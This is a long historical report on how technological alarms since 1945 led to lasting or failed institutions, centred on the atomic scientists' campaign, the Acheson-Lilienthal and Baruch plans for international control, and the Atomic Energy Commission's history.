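# Historical moments of technological alarm and the institutions they left behind

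## How alarm about a technology can become an institution

A technological alarm is a burst of public and official concern about a technology, lasting from a few months to a few years. In each of the several alarms since 1945, people called for new rules and new bodies, and usually got part of what they asked for. Some of those bodies are still operating decades later, while others closed or never opened. The question for each alarm is therefore what was still working ten years later.

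The comparison covers six alarms.

- The atomic bomb: after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, scientists who had helped to build the bomb campaigned for civilian rather than military authority over atomic energy, and for "international control", the 1940s term for placing it under a world authority or a binding multilateral agreement.
- Recombinant DNA: in 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until someone had worked out how dangerous they were, an agreed temporary halt of the kind known as a moratorium.
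- Three Mile Island: in March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at a power station in Pennsylvania, and Americans began to ask who was checking on the people who ran nuclear plants.
- The arms race of the early 1980s: a mass movement called on the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals, and scientists warned in 1983 that smoke from burning cities could bring on a "nuclear winter".
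- Climate change: during the hot, dry American summer of 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun, and politicians started to talk about cutting emissions.
- AI: in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, researchers and company heads signed public letters, one of which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

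### What counts as lasting

An institution here means a standing body, a treaty or a set of rules that continues to operate without its founders. A conference is not an institution, and neither is a commission of inquiry that disbands after delivering its report, but rules written at a conference may be.

An institution is durable if, at least ten years after it began, it still operates and people still use it for its purpose. The second condition is needed because an organisation can carry on with the same task out of inertia when nobody challenges it, as Peters and Hogwood (1985) point out in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. For example, an office that still has a budget but publishes reports nobody reads is not durable.

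The ten-year threshold is a convention, but it has some support. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a study of how the US Congress and the press responded to epidemics, used 25 years of data because changes in policy often take a decade or more to become apparent. AI bodies founded in 2023 cannot pass the test before 2033, so until then we can say only whether they still exist.

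Survival also says little about what a body does all day. Four functions make the comparison possible:

- To assess is to report evidence, as a weather service does when it forecasts a storm and leaves people to decide whether to travel.
- To advise is to recommend action, as a doctor does who tells a patient to stop smoking.
- To inspect is to check conduct, as a hygiene officer does in a restaurant kitchen.
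- To bind is to impose an obligation, as a speed limit does.

One body may do more than one of these, and the combination affects what it can achieve. An inspector who cannot close a kitchen depends on someone else to act on the report, and a speed limit on a road without police depends on drivers choosing to obey it. A body that has assessed evidence for forty years is durable by any definition, but it may never have stopped anyone from doing anything.

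### Three accounts of what follows a scare

For half a century, political scientists have studied how public attention turns into policy. Three accounts dominate, and they differ most over what happens after a scare passes.

The oldest account is the issue-attention cycle. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that American public attention rarely stays on a domestic problem for long, even a serious, unsolved one. The cycle has five stages. In the pre-problem stage, the condition is already bad, often worse than it will be later, but only experts and interest groups are worried. Then a dramatic series of events brings "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", in which the public notices the problem and believes that a determined government can fix it soon. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes from arrangements that benefit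 some people, often millions. In the fourth, interest declines as people get discouraged, avoid thinking about the problem or get bored, while a newer issue draws public attention. In the fifth, the problem gets little attention for a long time, apart from occasional revivals of interest.

Downs argued in 1972 that any new institutions and programmes created while public interest is high "almost always persist" after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a War on Poverty agency that was still running many of its programmes, though with less money than the task required. But the agency dated from 1964, so it was too young to count as lasting under a ten-year rule.

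Peters and Hogwood tried to measure the cycle. They coded 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted what happened to a body after the first surge into three outcomes: maintenance, in which it keeps its original task; termination, in which the government abolishes it without replacing it; and succession, in which one or more new bodies replace it and take up similar problems. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and by their figures activity averaged 66 per cent higher after that decade than before it. Housing is an exception in their table, since it peaked in the 1940s and was no busier afterwards than before. Much of the later activity was succession. In commerce, where the New Deal had created many new bodies in the 1930s, 76 per cent of the changes in the 1940s were successions.

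This supports Downs's general point that government stays more active after a surge than it was before. It is weaker support for "almost always persist", because Peters and Hogwood counted events and did not follow each agency to its end. Succession also makes durability harder to judge, because a body can disappear while its task continues under another name.

They also found that Downs never made clear whether government acts before or after the public realises the cost. The order matters because an agency that already exists when enthusiasm cools has staff, a budget and clients with something to lose, and will not dissolve by itself. A proposal still on paper has no such defenders. So on this reading of Downs, whatever people set up early should usually survive the period after a scare, and most other proposals should fail.

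John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* gives an account of how anything gets set up in the first place. As DeLeo and colleagues summarise it, three streams of activity run through politics more or less separately. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn about these conditions from statistics, evaluations of existing programmes and sometimes a disaster. The proposal stream, which Kingdon called the "policy" stream, holds solutions that specialists have worked out and want adopted. The politics stream holds the party balance, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood as elected officials perceive it. When the three come together, a policy window opens, a short period in which a proposal that opponents had blocked can pass.

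Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. Drafting a workable scheme takes longer than public attention lasts, so a solution usually has to exist before the scare does. Kingdon's account therefore suggests looking for a plan that predates each alarm. It also predicts that the window will close after the scare, leaving those who missed it to wait for another. It explains much less about whether what was adopted will last, because Kingdon studied how issues and proposals reach the agenda, and later editions of the book did not extend the theory to what happens after that. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a recent review from the Washington research institution, treats adoption as a separate hurdle, which an idea clears only when government selects it over its rivals and formally makes it policy. An adopted policy then faces another hurdle in staying in use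 for ten years.

Thomas Birkland studied disasters, which were part of Kingdon's problem stream, as a subject of their own. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event, in a passage DeLeo and colleagues quote from the 1997 edition, as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a definable place or community, or reveals that such harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn of at virtually the same time. Birkland called such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance which of them will change the agenda. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that most of the events he studied did change the dominant issues in their field. They could also mobilize interest groups, some trying to widen the issue and others to contain it.

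Birkland is more hopeful than Downs about what an event can change, but less certain that change will follow. The standard example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989, which broke a years-long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution. The resulting Oil Pollution Act of 1990 substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to spills. School shootings repeatedly draw attention but seldom change policy, because the issue is bitterly contested and each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem. Drawing on this literature, DeLeo and colleagues add that a window for policy change usually opens after an accumulation of experience rather than a single event. They also caution that a new law is not proof of learning, since many laws passed after disasters just send more money to existing programmes. They counted eleven federal laws on COVID-19 between March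 and the third quarter of 2020, and judged that none was designed to reform institutions so as to prevent another pandemic.

Most technological alarms fit Birkland's definition badly, though Three Mile Island fits it well. Officials knew about the atomic bomb long before the public did, and the biologists of 1974 were worried about an accident that had not happened. DeLeo and colleagues suggest treating sudden events and slowly gathering indicators as two ends of a continuum, which suits climate change, and probably AI, better. A problem that builds over years gives officials time to prepare, while one that builds fast and then drags on can open more than one policy window.

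All three accounts assume that public attention matters to policy, but there is evidence against that. A study of 268 scholarly histories of US domestic policy since 1945, summarised by its author for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, found that significant policy change was no more likely on issues ranked as the country's most important problem. Change depended on coalition building inside government, which public concern usually failed to shift. Peters and Hogwood, however, had found that organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, and in the following decade in four more. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Peters and Hogwood counted every reshuffle of federal offices and sorted them by decade, a measure they admit is coarse, while the later study counted only major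 changes. A scare could quite possibly lead to a lot of reorganising without much reform.

All of this work is about the United States, and nearly all of it is about domestic policy. A treaty, by contrast, needs the consent of governments whose publics may not be alarmed. This report describes the six alarms before judging how well each account fits them.

### One alarm, several demands

People who fear the same thing often want different responses to it. *We've Been Here Before*, a historical essay for AI policymakers by Aidinoff and Kaiser, describes how this happened after 1945. Young scientists formed lobbying groups and campaigned for civilian control of the American nuclear complex. They succeeded when the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 transferred it from the War Department to a new civilian commission. Efforts to put atomic energy under international control failed in the same period,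 as suspicion grew between Washington and Moscow and news broke that Soviet spies had penetrated the wartime project.

The alarm of 1945 can't be judged as a single success or failure, because it led to two separate demands. Campaigners won civilian control of atomic energy, which needed a majority in Congress, but not international control, which needed Stalin's agreement. The first was only a partial victory, though, since the new civilian commission kept much of the wartime secrecy and the law classified whole categories of nuclear information by default.

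The DNA alarm similarly led to separate federal and local rules. The federal guidelines of June 1976 applied to researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, wanted more oversight, and in February 1977 it passed its own ordinance providing for city inspections of laboratories.

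Each demand needs its own history, covering who made it, which of the four functions it called for, what was created and what was still in use ten years later. Comparing two demands from the same alarm also helps show why some succeed, because both share the same frightened public and much the same newspapers. If one succeeded and the other failed, the amount of fear cannot explain the difference, which leaves factors such as cost, opponents and whether a draft was ready.

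### The choice of cases

In all six alarms, concern reached both the public and officials, and people asked for particular rules or bodies whose fate can be traced. Five are old enough for the ten-year test. The sixth, AI in 2023, has led people to look back at the other five. Climate change differs somewhat from the rest, since the worry was about emissions from many technologies rather than about any one machine.

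The list of cases is not a random sample, and it leans towards alarms that people remember well. It includes both the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, and Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA. Aidinoff and Kaiser complain that commentators on new technology keep returning to these two. When an alarm leaves a treaty or an agency, somebody keeps the archive and marks the anniversaries. Alarms that left nothing are easy to forget, so the list is almost certainly missing some of them.

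The bias can also hide alarms that left lasting institutions. Aidinoff and Kaiser also describe the outcry in the early 1970s over abuses in medical research, above all the Tuskegee study of syphilis in Black men in Alabama. Lists of technological alarms seldom mention this outcry, though it led to the National Research Act of 1974 and to the local boards that still review federally funded research on human subjects. Still, the more likely error is to overestimate what alarms leave behind. If four of six famous alarms left something durable, that would not mean that two thirds of all alarms do. Comparing demands within a single alarm reduces this problem, because the failed demands of a famous alarm are on record along with the successful ones.

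## The atomic scientists and the failed plan for international control, 1944 to 1946

The first warnings about a nuclear arms race came more than a year before Hiroshima, while the bomb was still secret and untested. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, saw Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating over international control. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he called for a complete exchange of scientific information and some "guarantee of common security". Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that he did not say how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to the weapons and factories.

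Bohr persuaded neither Roosevelt nor Churchill. He left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking that he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for talking to Soviet citizens about atomic matters.

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the most senior managers of American wartime science, told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing the science with everyone, keeping only military and manufacturing details secret, and having an international organisation carry out inspections. The Franck Report, written by a group of Manhattan Project scientists in June 1945, made much the same forecast. It predicted an arms race and a Soviet bomb within a few years, and denied that there was any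 "atomic secret" to keep.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, which proved the scientists right. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had usually said it would take twenty years. He was relying partly on a secret American effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, so few people could contradict him. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, secrecy rules also kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from arguing the point properly in late 1944 and early 1945. By August 1945 the US government had received several warnings, but nobody had worked out a plan.

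### Alarm and lobbying in late 1945

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public. Between October and December about thirty of them went to Washington to lobby, and they gave many interviews, radio talks and speeches. Their audience was receptive because many Americans believed that any future major war would be an atomic one, with whole cities destroyed and millions dead, and the war they had just lived through made ordinary diplomacy look like a failure.

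Public support for international control was weaker than the level of fear might suggest. In polls from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought that other countries would soon build one. In October, 67 per cent liked the idea of the great powers agreeing never to use the bomb as a weapon, but only 17 per cent supported control through the United Nations Security Council, which suggests that most people wanted a promise and far fewer wanted a new authority to enforce it.

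The scientists were also caught up in the domestic fight over civilian control, which ended in the Atomic Energy Act. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, thought that in 1946 they gave far more energy and thought to the domestic fight than to analysing American plans for international control. They were also divided over it. Bush, Conant and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, supported a bill that the army liked, but most of the younger scientists opposed it.

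Even so, the government moved quickly. On 15 November 1945, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared in favour of international control because the bomb was destructive on a new scale, there was no adequate defence against it, and no country could keep a monopoly on it. The same month, Bush wrote the first proposal for introducing control in stages. Countries would begin by sharing basic science through a UN agency, then accept inspections while exchanging more sensitive information. In the last stage, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

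James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to negotiate with. When it didn't, he took a version of Bush's proposal to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly created the commission in January 1946, when the Americans had only an outline of a plan to present to it.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

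Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to fill in the outline. The committee appointed five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and supplied electricity. Oppenheimer was the only physicist, and the other three were executives at New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. Oppenheimer taught his colleagues how the bomb worked and then drafted most of the text. The group worked almost full time for seven weeks, toured the facilities at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and finished on 16 March 1946.

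In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard for a ban on the bomb, although they had begun with that idea. They did so because a country making nuclear power and a country making bombs do most of the same things. Both mine and process uranium, and a reactor that produces heat for electricity also produces plutonium. An inspector who finds such a reactor learns very little, because whether it is legal depends on what the owner means to do with the plutonium.

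Inspection would require an enormous number of people. By one estimate, a single plant for separating uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and accounts. Somebody would also have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that good people would want such a job, and compared the likely recruits with the men who had joined Prohibition squads. Mediocre inspectors would soon fall behind the technology, and could hardly search for a kind of factory they didn't know existed. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

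*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the consultants' published text is usually called, proposed transferring ownership of the dangerous parts of the industry to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own uranium and thorium, or control them through leases, wherever they occurred in useful quantities. Uranium was the natural point of control because it was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could be turned into an explosive, but only by someone who already had a fair amount of uranium. The consultants also believed that rich deposits of both occurred in relatively few places.

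Ownership makes inspection much simpler. If the Authority is the only lawful miner of uranium, anyone else breaks the rules as soon as they open a mine, and inspectors do not need to establish the motive. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light" and applied the same reasoning to reactors that made plutonium. They still considered inspection vital, but inspectors would be looking for mines and reactors that the Authority did not own.

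The plan divided atomic energy into dangerous and safe activities. Only the Authority could carry out the dangerous ones, which were mining, refining, producing material that could go into a bomb, and research on explosives. It would run its own reactors and take over existing American plants, including those at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Governments and companies could do peaceful research and run power stations, which the plan classed as safe, under licence from the Authority and with lighter inspection.

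Giving laboratories to the Authority had two advantages. Its staff would know about new dangers before anyone else, and the interesting work would attract better scientists than policing could. But it also meant that an international body would study atomic weapons. The consultants accepted this because they thought ignorance about such weapons was itself dangerous.

The line between safe and dangerous activities depended on Oppenheimer's hope that reactor fuel could be "denatured", or mixed with another isotope of the same element so that it would still run a power station but would not explode. Chemical methods cannot separate isotopes of one element, so in theory a country could not easily undo the mixture. The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill and the right installations could remove the added isotope, and that future discoveries might move the line. Other scientists,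 and Groves, attacked the idea soon after the plan became public, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that history has not borne it out. The mistake affected the whole design, because if a government could make bombs from the fuel in its power stations, those stations belonged on the dangerous side of the line. The Authority would then have to run them all or return to the kind of mass inspection that the consultants had ruled out.

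The Acheson-Lilienthal report also proposed spreading the Authority's plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would come out far ahead if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized them. The balance could hardly have worked without plants on or near Soviet territory, a seemingly generous offer to a country that in 1946 was still struggling to build its first experimental reactor. But the Authority would have controlled the plants for as long as it lasted, and Soviet officials expected Americans to control the Authority. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that any such organisation would in reality probably be American.

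### Baruch's version and Gromyko's reply

The consultants were writing at a bad time. In February and March 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent the "Long Telegram", arguing against cooperation with the Soviet government.

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the UN commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Truman let him shape the policy, and Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan. The scientists were unhappy but had no effective response. Oppenheimer had already made a poor impression on Truman, who called him a "cry-baby scientist", and no other scientist belonged to the president's inner circle.

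Baruch presented his proposal on 14 June 1946 and opened *The Baruch Plan* (1946) by telling the delegates, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." He kept the Authority but, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, made four important changes.

Baruch's most famous proposed change was to remove the veto in atomic matters. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block any substantive decision, and he wanted to stop a country caught cheating from using that right to protect itself. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. His plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. It gave private industry much more of the mining and refining, leaving the Authority to own or manage only what was "potentially dangerous to world security". Accounts differ on that last change. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams,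 2005), a retrospective for the Carnegie Endowment, describes all uranium mining as still belonging to the Authority.

Baruch spent most of his effort on removing the veto, which was probably the least useful of the four changes. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by going to war, and no vote at the United Nations could stop them. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar criticisms. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, so he could not easily give way. For the Soviet Union, the veto was the main protection in an organisation where the United States and its allies had most of the votes.

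Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing that disarmament come first. Countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Violations would be a "crime against humanity", and each country would set the penalties in its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of information and monitor compliance, and the Council's permanent members would keep their veto.

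This was close to the ban that the American consultants had rejected in March. Each government would have been responsible for punishing its own violations, and a permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed any action against it. Historians generally think that the Soviet government did not expect the United States to accept, and made the offer for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

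### Who had to go first

Both plans ended, at least on paper, in a world without national atomic weapons. The two sides disagreed about the order of the steps, and under the American plan each step left one side or the other vulnerable.

1. **Talks.** The United States would have to explain enough science for other governments to judge the proposal. In its covering letter to the consultants' report, Acheson's committee estimated that this might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme. The Soviet Union would give up nothing yet, but American factories could continue to make bombs.
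2. **The survey.** Under Baruch's version the Soviet Union would now reveal its uranium and its facilities. American war planners in the late 1940s had great trouble choosing Soviet targets because they had so little intelligence, and a survey would have helped them. The United States could also take the information and leave. Wallace compared this to asking the Russians to show their only two cards before the Americans had decided whether to go on playing.
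3. **Mines, then plants.** The Authority would take over raw materials first and production later. The United States would lose its hold on the uranium supply, then hand over industrial know-how and its plants, and might reveal how few bombs it had, which was around seven at the end of 1946. The Soviet Union would lose the right to build the plants that its own bomb required, while the American bombs still existed.
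4. **The bombs.** Only at the end would the United States give up its weapons. By then it would have no atomic advantage to set against the Soviet army in Europe, which American officials took seriously because their own forces had gone home so fast. The Soviet Union would finally get what it wanted, but years later, and only if no American government had changed its mind.

Even before Baruch presented his plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, and Acheson's committee had stressed that the report's plan did not require a halt at the outset. The consultants argued in the report that control would only speed up the end of a monopoly that was bound to disappear anyway. This argument made good sense if one expected a Soviet bomb within a few years, as Bush and Conant did, but much less if one accepted Groves's longer estimate.

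Gromyko's proposed sequence reversed the risks. The Soviet Union had no atomic weapons to give up, but the United States would lose its arsenal in three months and then have to rely on the word of a government whose factories it couldn't inspect.

It is hard to find an order of concessions that would have satisfied both countries. American bombs and Soviet secrecy were each worth most to their owner while the other side kept its advantage. Inspection had the same problem. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that Moscow would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington as a threat to its existence, because inspectors who found a hidden bomb factory would also have identified a target for attack.

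### The vote of December 1946

Neither side moved much in the following six months. The Americans disagreed among themselves about the veto, but they never considered concessions on the rest of the package, according to *international control*, a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office. At the end of December, ten countries voted in favour and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

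Sources differ on where this vote took place. Zaidi and Dafoe write of a final vote in the Security Council, although they also describe the ten votes as those of the Atomic Energy Commission. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), and Williams both place the vote in the Commission. The numbers support Holloway. The Commission had twelve members, while the Security Council had eleven at that time, so twelve countries could not have voted there.

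The Commission approved a report to the Security Council that included Baruch's proposals, so the two abstentions did not veto anything. They showed that the Soviet Union would use its veto later if anyone tried to turn the report into a binding decision in the Council. No one made that attempt. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, records that the Council returned the question to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and the talks stopped in November 1949, two months after the world learned of the Soviet bomb.

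The plan was further from success than the vote of ten to none suggests. One of the ten votes was American, and the other nine governments were fairly easy to win over, because most were friendly to the United States and only Britain had a serious programme of its own to give up. The plan needed the consent of the Soviet government, over which American public alarm had no influence.

### Whether anyone wasted a chance

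Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests from Germany to Iran. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe, or could stay ahead in any race. Stalin wanted a bomb of his own and did not want foreign inspectors. Better drafting or calmer negotiators would not have removed any of these causes.

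There is fairly strong evidence that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. He started a crash programme to build it in August 1945, before anyone had offered him a plan for international control, and kept it going throughout the talks. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain of this, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his weapons either. A diplomat's memory after so long is not the best evidence, but it fits what Stalin did.

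Cables from Stalin's papers, which Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center essay, are more ambiguous. In October 1946 Skobel'tsyn complained to his superiors that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to reject verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, proposed adding permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet offer, and Stalin approved two days later.

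Holloway thinks that Stalin and Molotov wanted to criticise the American plan while having a respectable alternative of their own, and that the care they took over the offer does not show that they believed in an agreement or wanted one. The details of the offer support him. Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out control, which gave Stalin a reason to add a paragraph on control whether or not he meant it. The new inspectors would also have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

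Critics of American policy have good evidence too. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. "America can get what it wants if she insists on it", Baruch said (quoted in Williams). Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, around the time of Baruch's speech, and his administration then negotiated mainly for propaganda. Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Writing in 1948, he accepted that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation for the plan's failure. But Summerscales (2026) recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, an article in a Los Alamos journal, that Oppenheimer also blamed his own government for working through UN forums with no real power instead of approaching the Soviet leaders directly.

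If Baruch had presented the consultants' plan unchanged, the Soviet Union would have kept its veto and would not have faced an explicit threat of punishment or a demand to survey its resources first. Summerscales writes that Soviet officials had been cautiously interested in that earlier plan, though he cites no document for this. But it too would have brought foreigners onto Soviet territory, where they would have stayed to run the uranium mines, and it would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the last stage. *Pravda*'s first detailed attack on Baruch's plan concentrated on this last point, asking why the United States could go on making bombs for most of the transition. So Baruch probably made it easier for Stalin to refuse and harder for other countries to blame Stalin for refusing, but it is doubtful that he turned a likely success into a failure.

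The argument about timing is harder to dismiss. Stalin ordered the crash programme in the month Hiroshima was bombed, so an approach in 1944, as Bohr wanted, would have reached him before he committed himself. Nobody can say how he would have answered. The cables that Holloway discusses begin in October 1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one. American officials had been discovering Soviet atomic espionage since 1943, which already gave them reason for distrust, and Bohr had no detailed scheme to offer. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe include equality in both conventional and nuclear strength among the very different circumstances in which control might have worked, and the two powers were at least equal in nuclear weapons in 1944, since neither had any.

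## What nuclear control became after the Baruch Plan

While Baruch and Gromyko argued at the United Nations, the campaign for civilian control of atomic energy was succeeding in Congress. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech. Governments created a lasting international nuclear agency eleven years later, after a scare about the hydrogen bomb.

### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

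The War Department had its bill ready first. Officials had been drafting it since before Hiroshima, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945 with Truman's support. It would have put all forms of atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians, and made leaking atomic information punishable by prison. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) gives the maximum penalty as ten years and $10,000, while the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives it as five years and $100,000.

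May at first allowed one day of hearings and heard mostly from people close to the War Department, including Groves and Bush. Szilard and other physicists called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", and May gave them a second day, when they argued that the secrecy rules would keep young scientists out of the field. Critics also noticed that the president could, in some circumstances, appoint military officers to the two top posts.

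By the end of October the four main Manhattan Project sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The objectors' best-known colleagues, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Oppenheimer, considered the bill acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But they had allies outside physics, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the CIO, a federation of trade unions. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge.

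The scientists beat the army by slowing Congress down until they had a draft bill of their own. They could do this because everyone they had to persuade was in Washington. On a simple reading of Kingdon, the army should have won, since it had a finished draft when the policy window opened.

They did not get everything they wanted. After the spy scandal of February 1946, Congress tightened the secrecy provisions. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists heavy punishments for passing on nuclear secrets among the last-minute changes. Congress also added a Military Liaison Committee, which could take its disputes with the new commission to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and through them to the president.

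### The Atomic Energy Commission, 1947 to 1975

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the owner of all fissionable material in the United States and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Anyone moving more than a trivial amount of mined uranium needed a licence. This arrangement resembled the Acheson-Lilienthal plan on a national scale, and Lilienthal became the AEC's first chairman. Congress did not need his report as a model, because the May-Johnson bill already contained much the same monopoly.

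Civilian control came to cover the production and use of nuclear weapons, but not their custody. Under Truman, the AEC kept custody of almost all the bombs. But the Act let a president order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces, and from Eisenhower's presidency onward the military held nearly all of them. Civilians continued to make the weapons, and the military still needed the president's authority to use them.

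By 1954 American officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead of them in nuclear power, and Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that opened the technology to private companies. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how the act left the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with three jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. The book, by two historians who worked for the agency that inherited the AEC's safety duties, concludes that one body could not do all three.

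Their evidence is mostly persuasive. In 1955 AEC commissioner Willard Libby worried that "unnecessary regulation" would stop nuclear power before it got started. Soon afterwards the AEC let a group of utilities build an experimental reactor beside Lake Erie, despite its safety advisers' reservations. In the late 1960s it refused to regulate the hot water that reactors discharged into rivers, because its legal powers covered only radiation. The courts agreed, but the AEC also opposed bills to widen its powers unless coal and oil plants had to follow the same rules. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery" of the law. A year later the AEC had to abandon a plan to bury radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine, after the state geologist and others raised well-founded doubts about the site. Walker and Wellock add that the AEC's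 staff also imposed strict requirements against the industry's wishes, and that the controversies kept the public from noticing this.

Opponents of nuclear power wanted to take regulation away from the AEC because it also promoted the industry. Supporters wanted a split too, to speed up licensing. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could license reactors faster. In 1974 Congress divided the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

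Peters and Hogwood would call this succession, since both halves of the work continued under other names. The AEC had lasted 28 years, well past the ten-year mark. It lost the public's trust largely over reactor safety, which had barely come up in 1945, before anyone had built a nuclear power station.

### The scientists' own organisations

The campaign of 1945 also left the scientists with organisations of their own. The Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists, started in Washington with a small office and one secretary. In December 1945 scientists in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes how both pressed for civilian control and some form of international control.

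The Federation had unusual power in its first year because senators needed someone to explain the physics, and few people outside the Manhattan Project could do it. That advantage shrank once the government had its own scientific advisers, including a committee of nine civilians that the 1946 Act attached to the AEC. The Federation now publishes estimates of how many warheads each country has, which are useful because governments reveal so little. The *Bulletin* can attract a lot of attention when it moves its clock, but a panel decides the time, and the decision doesn't oblige anyone to act.

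The Pugwash conferences began with a manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955, after the first hydrogen bombs, calling on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the meetings have continued since. They allowed American and Soviet scientists to discuss matters such as how to detect a nuclear test in private, at a time when official talks were often stuck. Participants could take ideas home but could not commit their governments, and the Soviet scientists needed permission to attend. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders. Its influence on any particular treaty is hard to prove, because the meetings were private and many participants also advised their governments.

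All three organisations assess and advise, but none can carry out inspections or make binding decisions. That probably helped them last, because they cost little and no government had to give anything up for them.

### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

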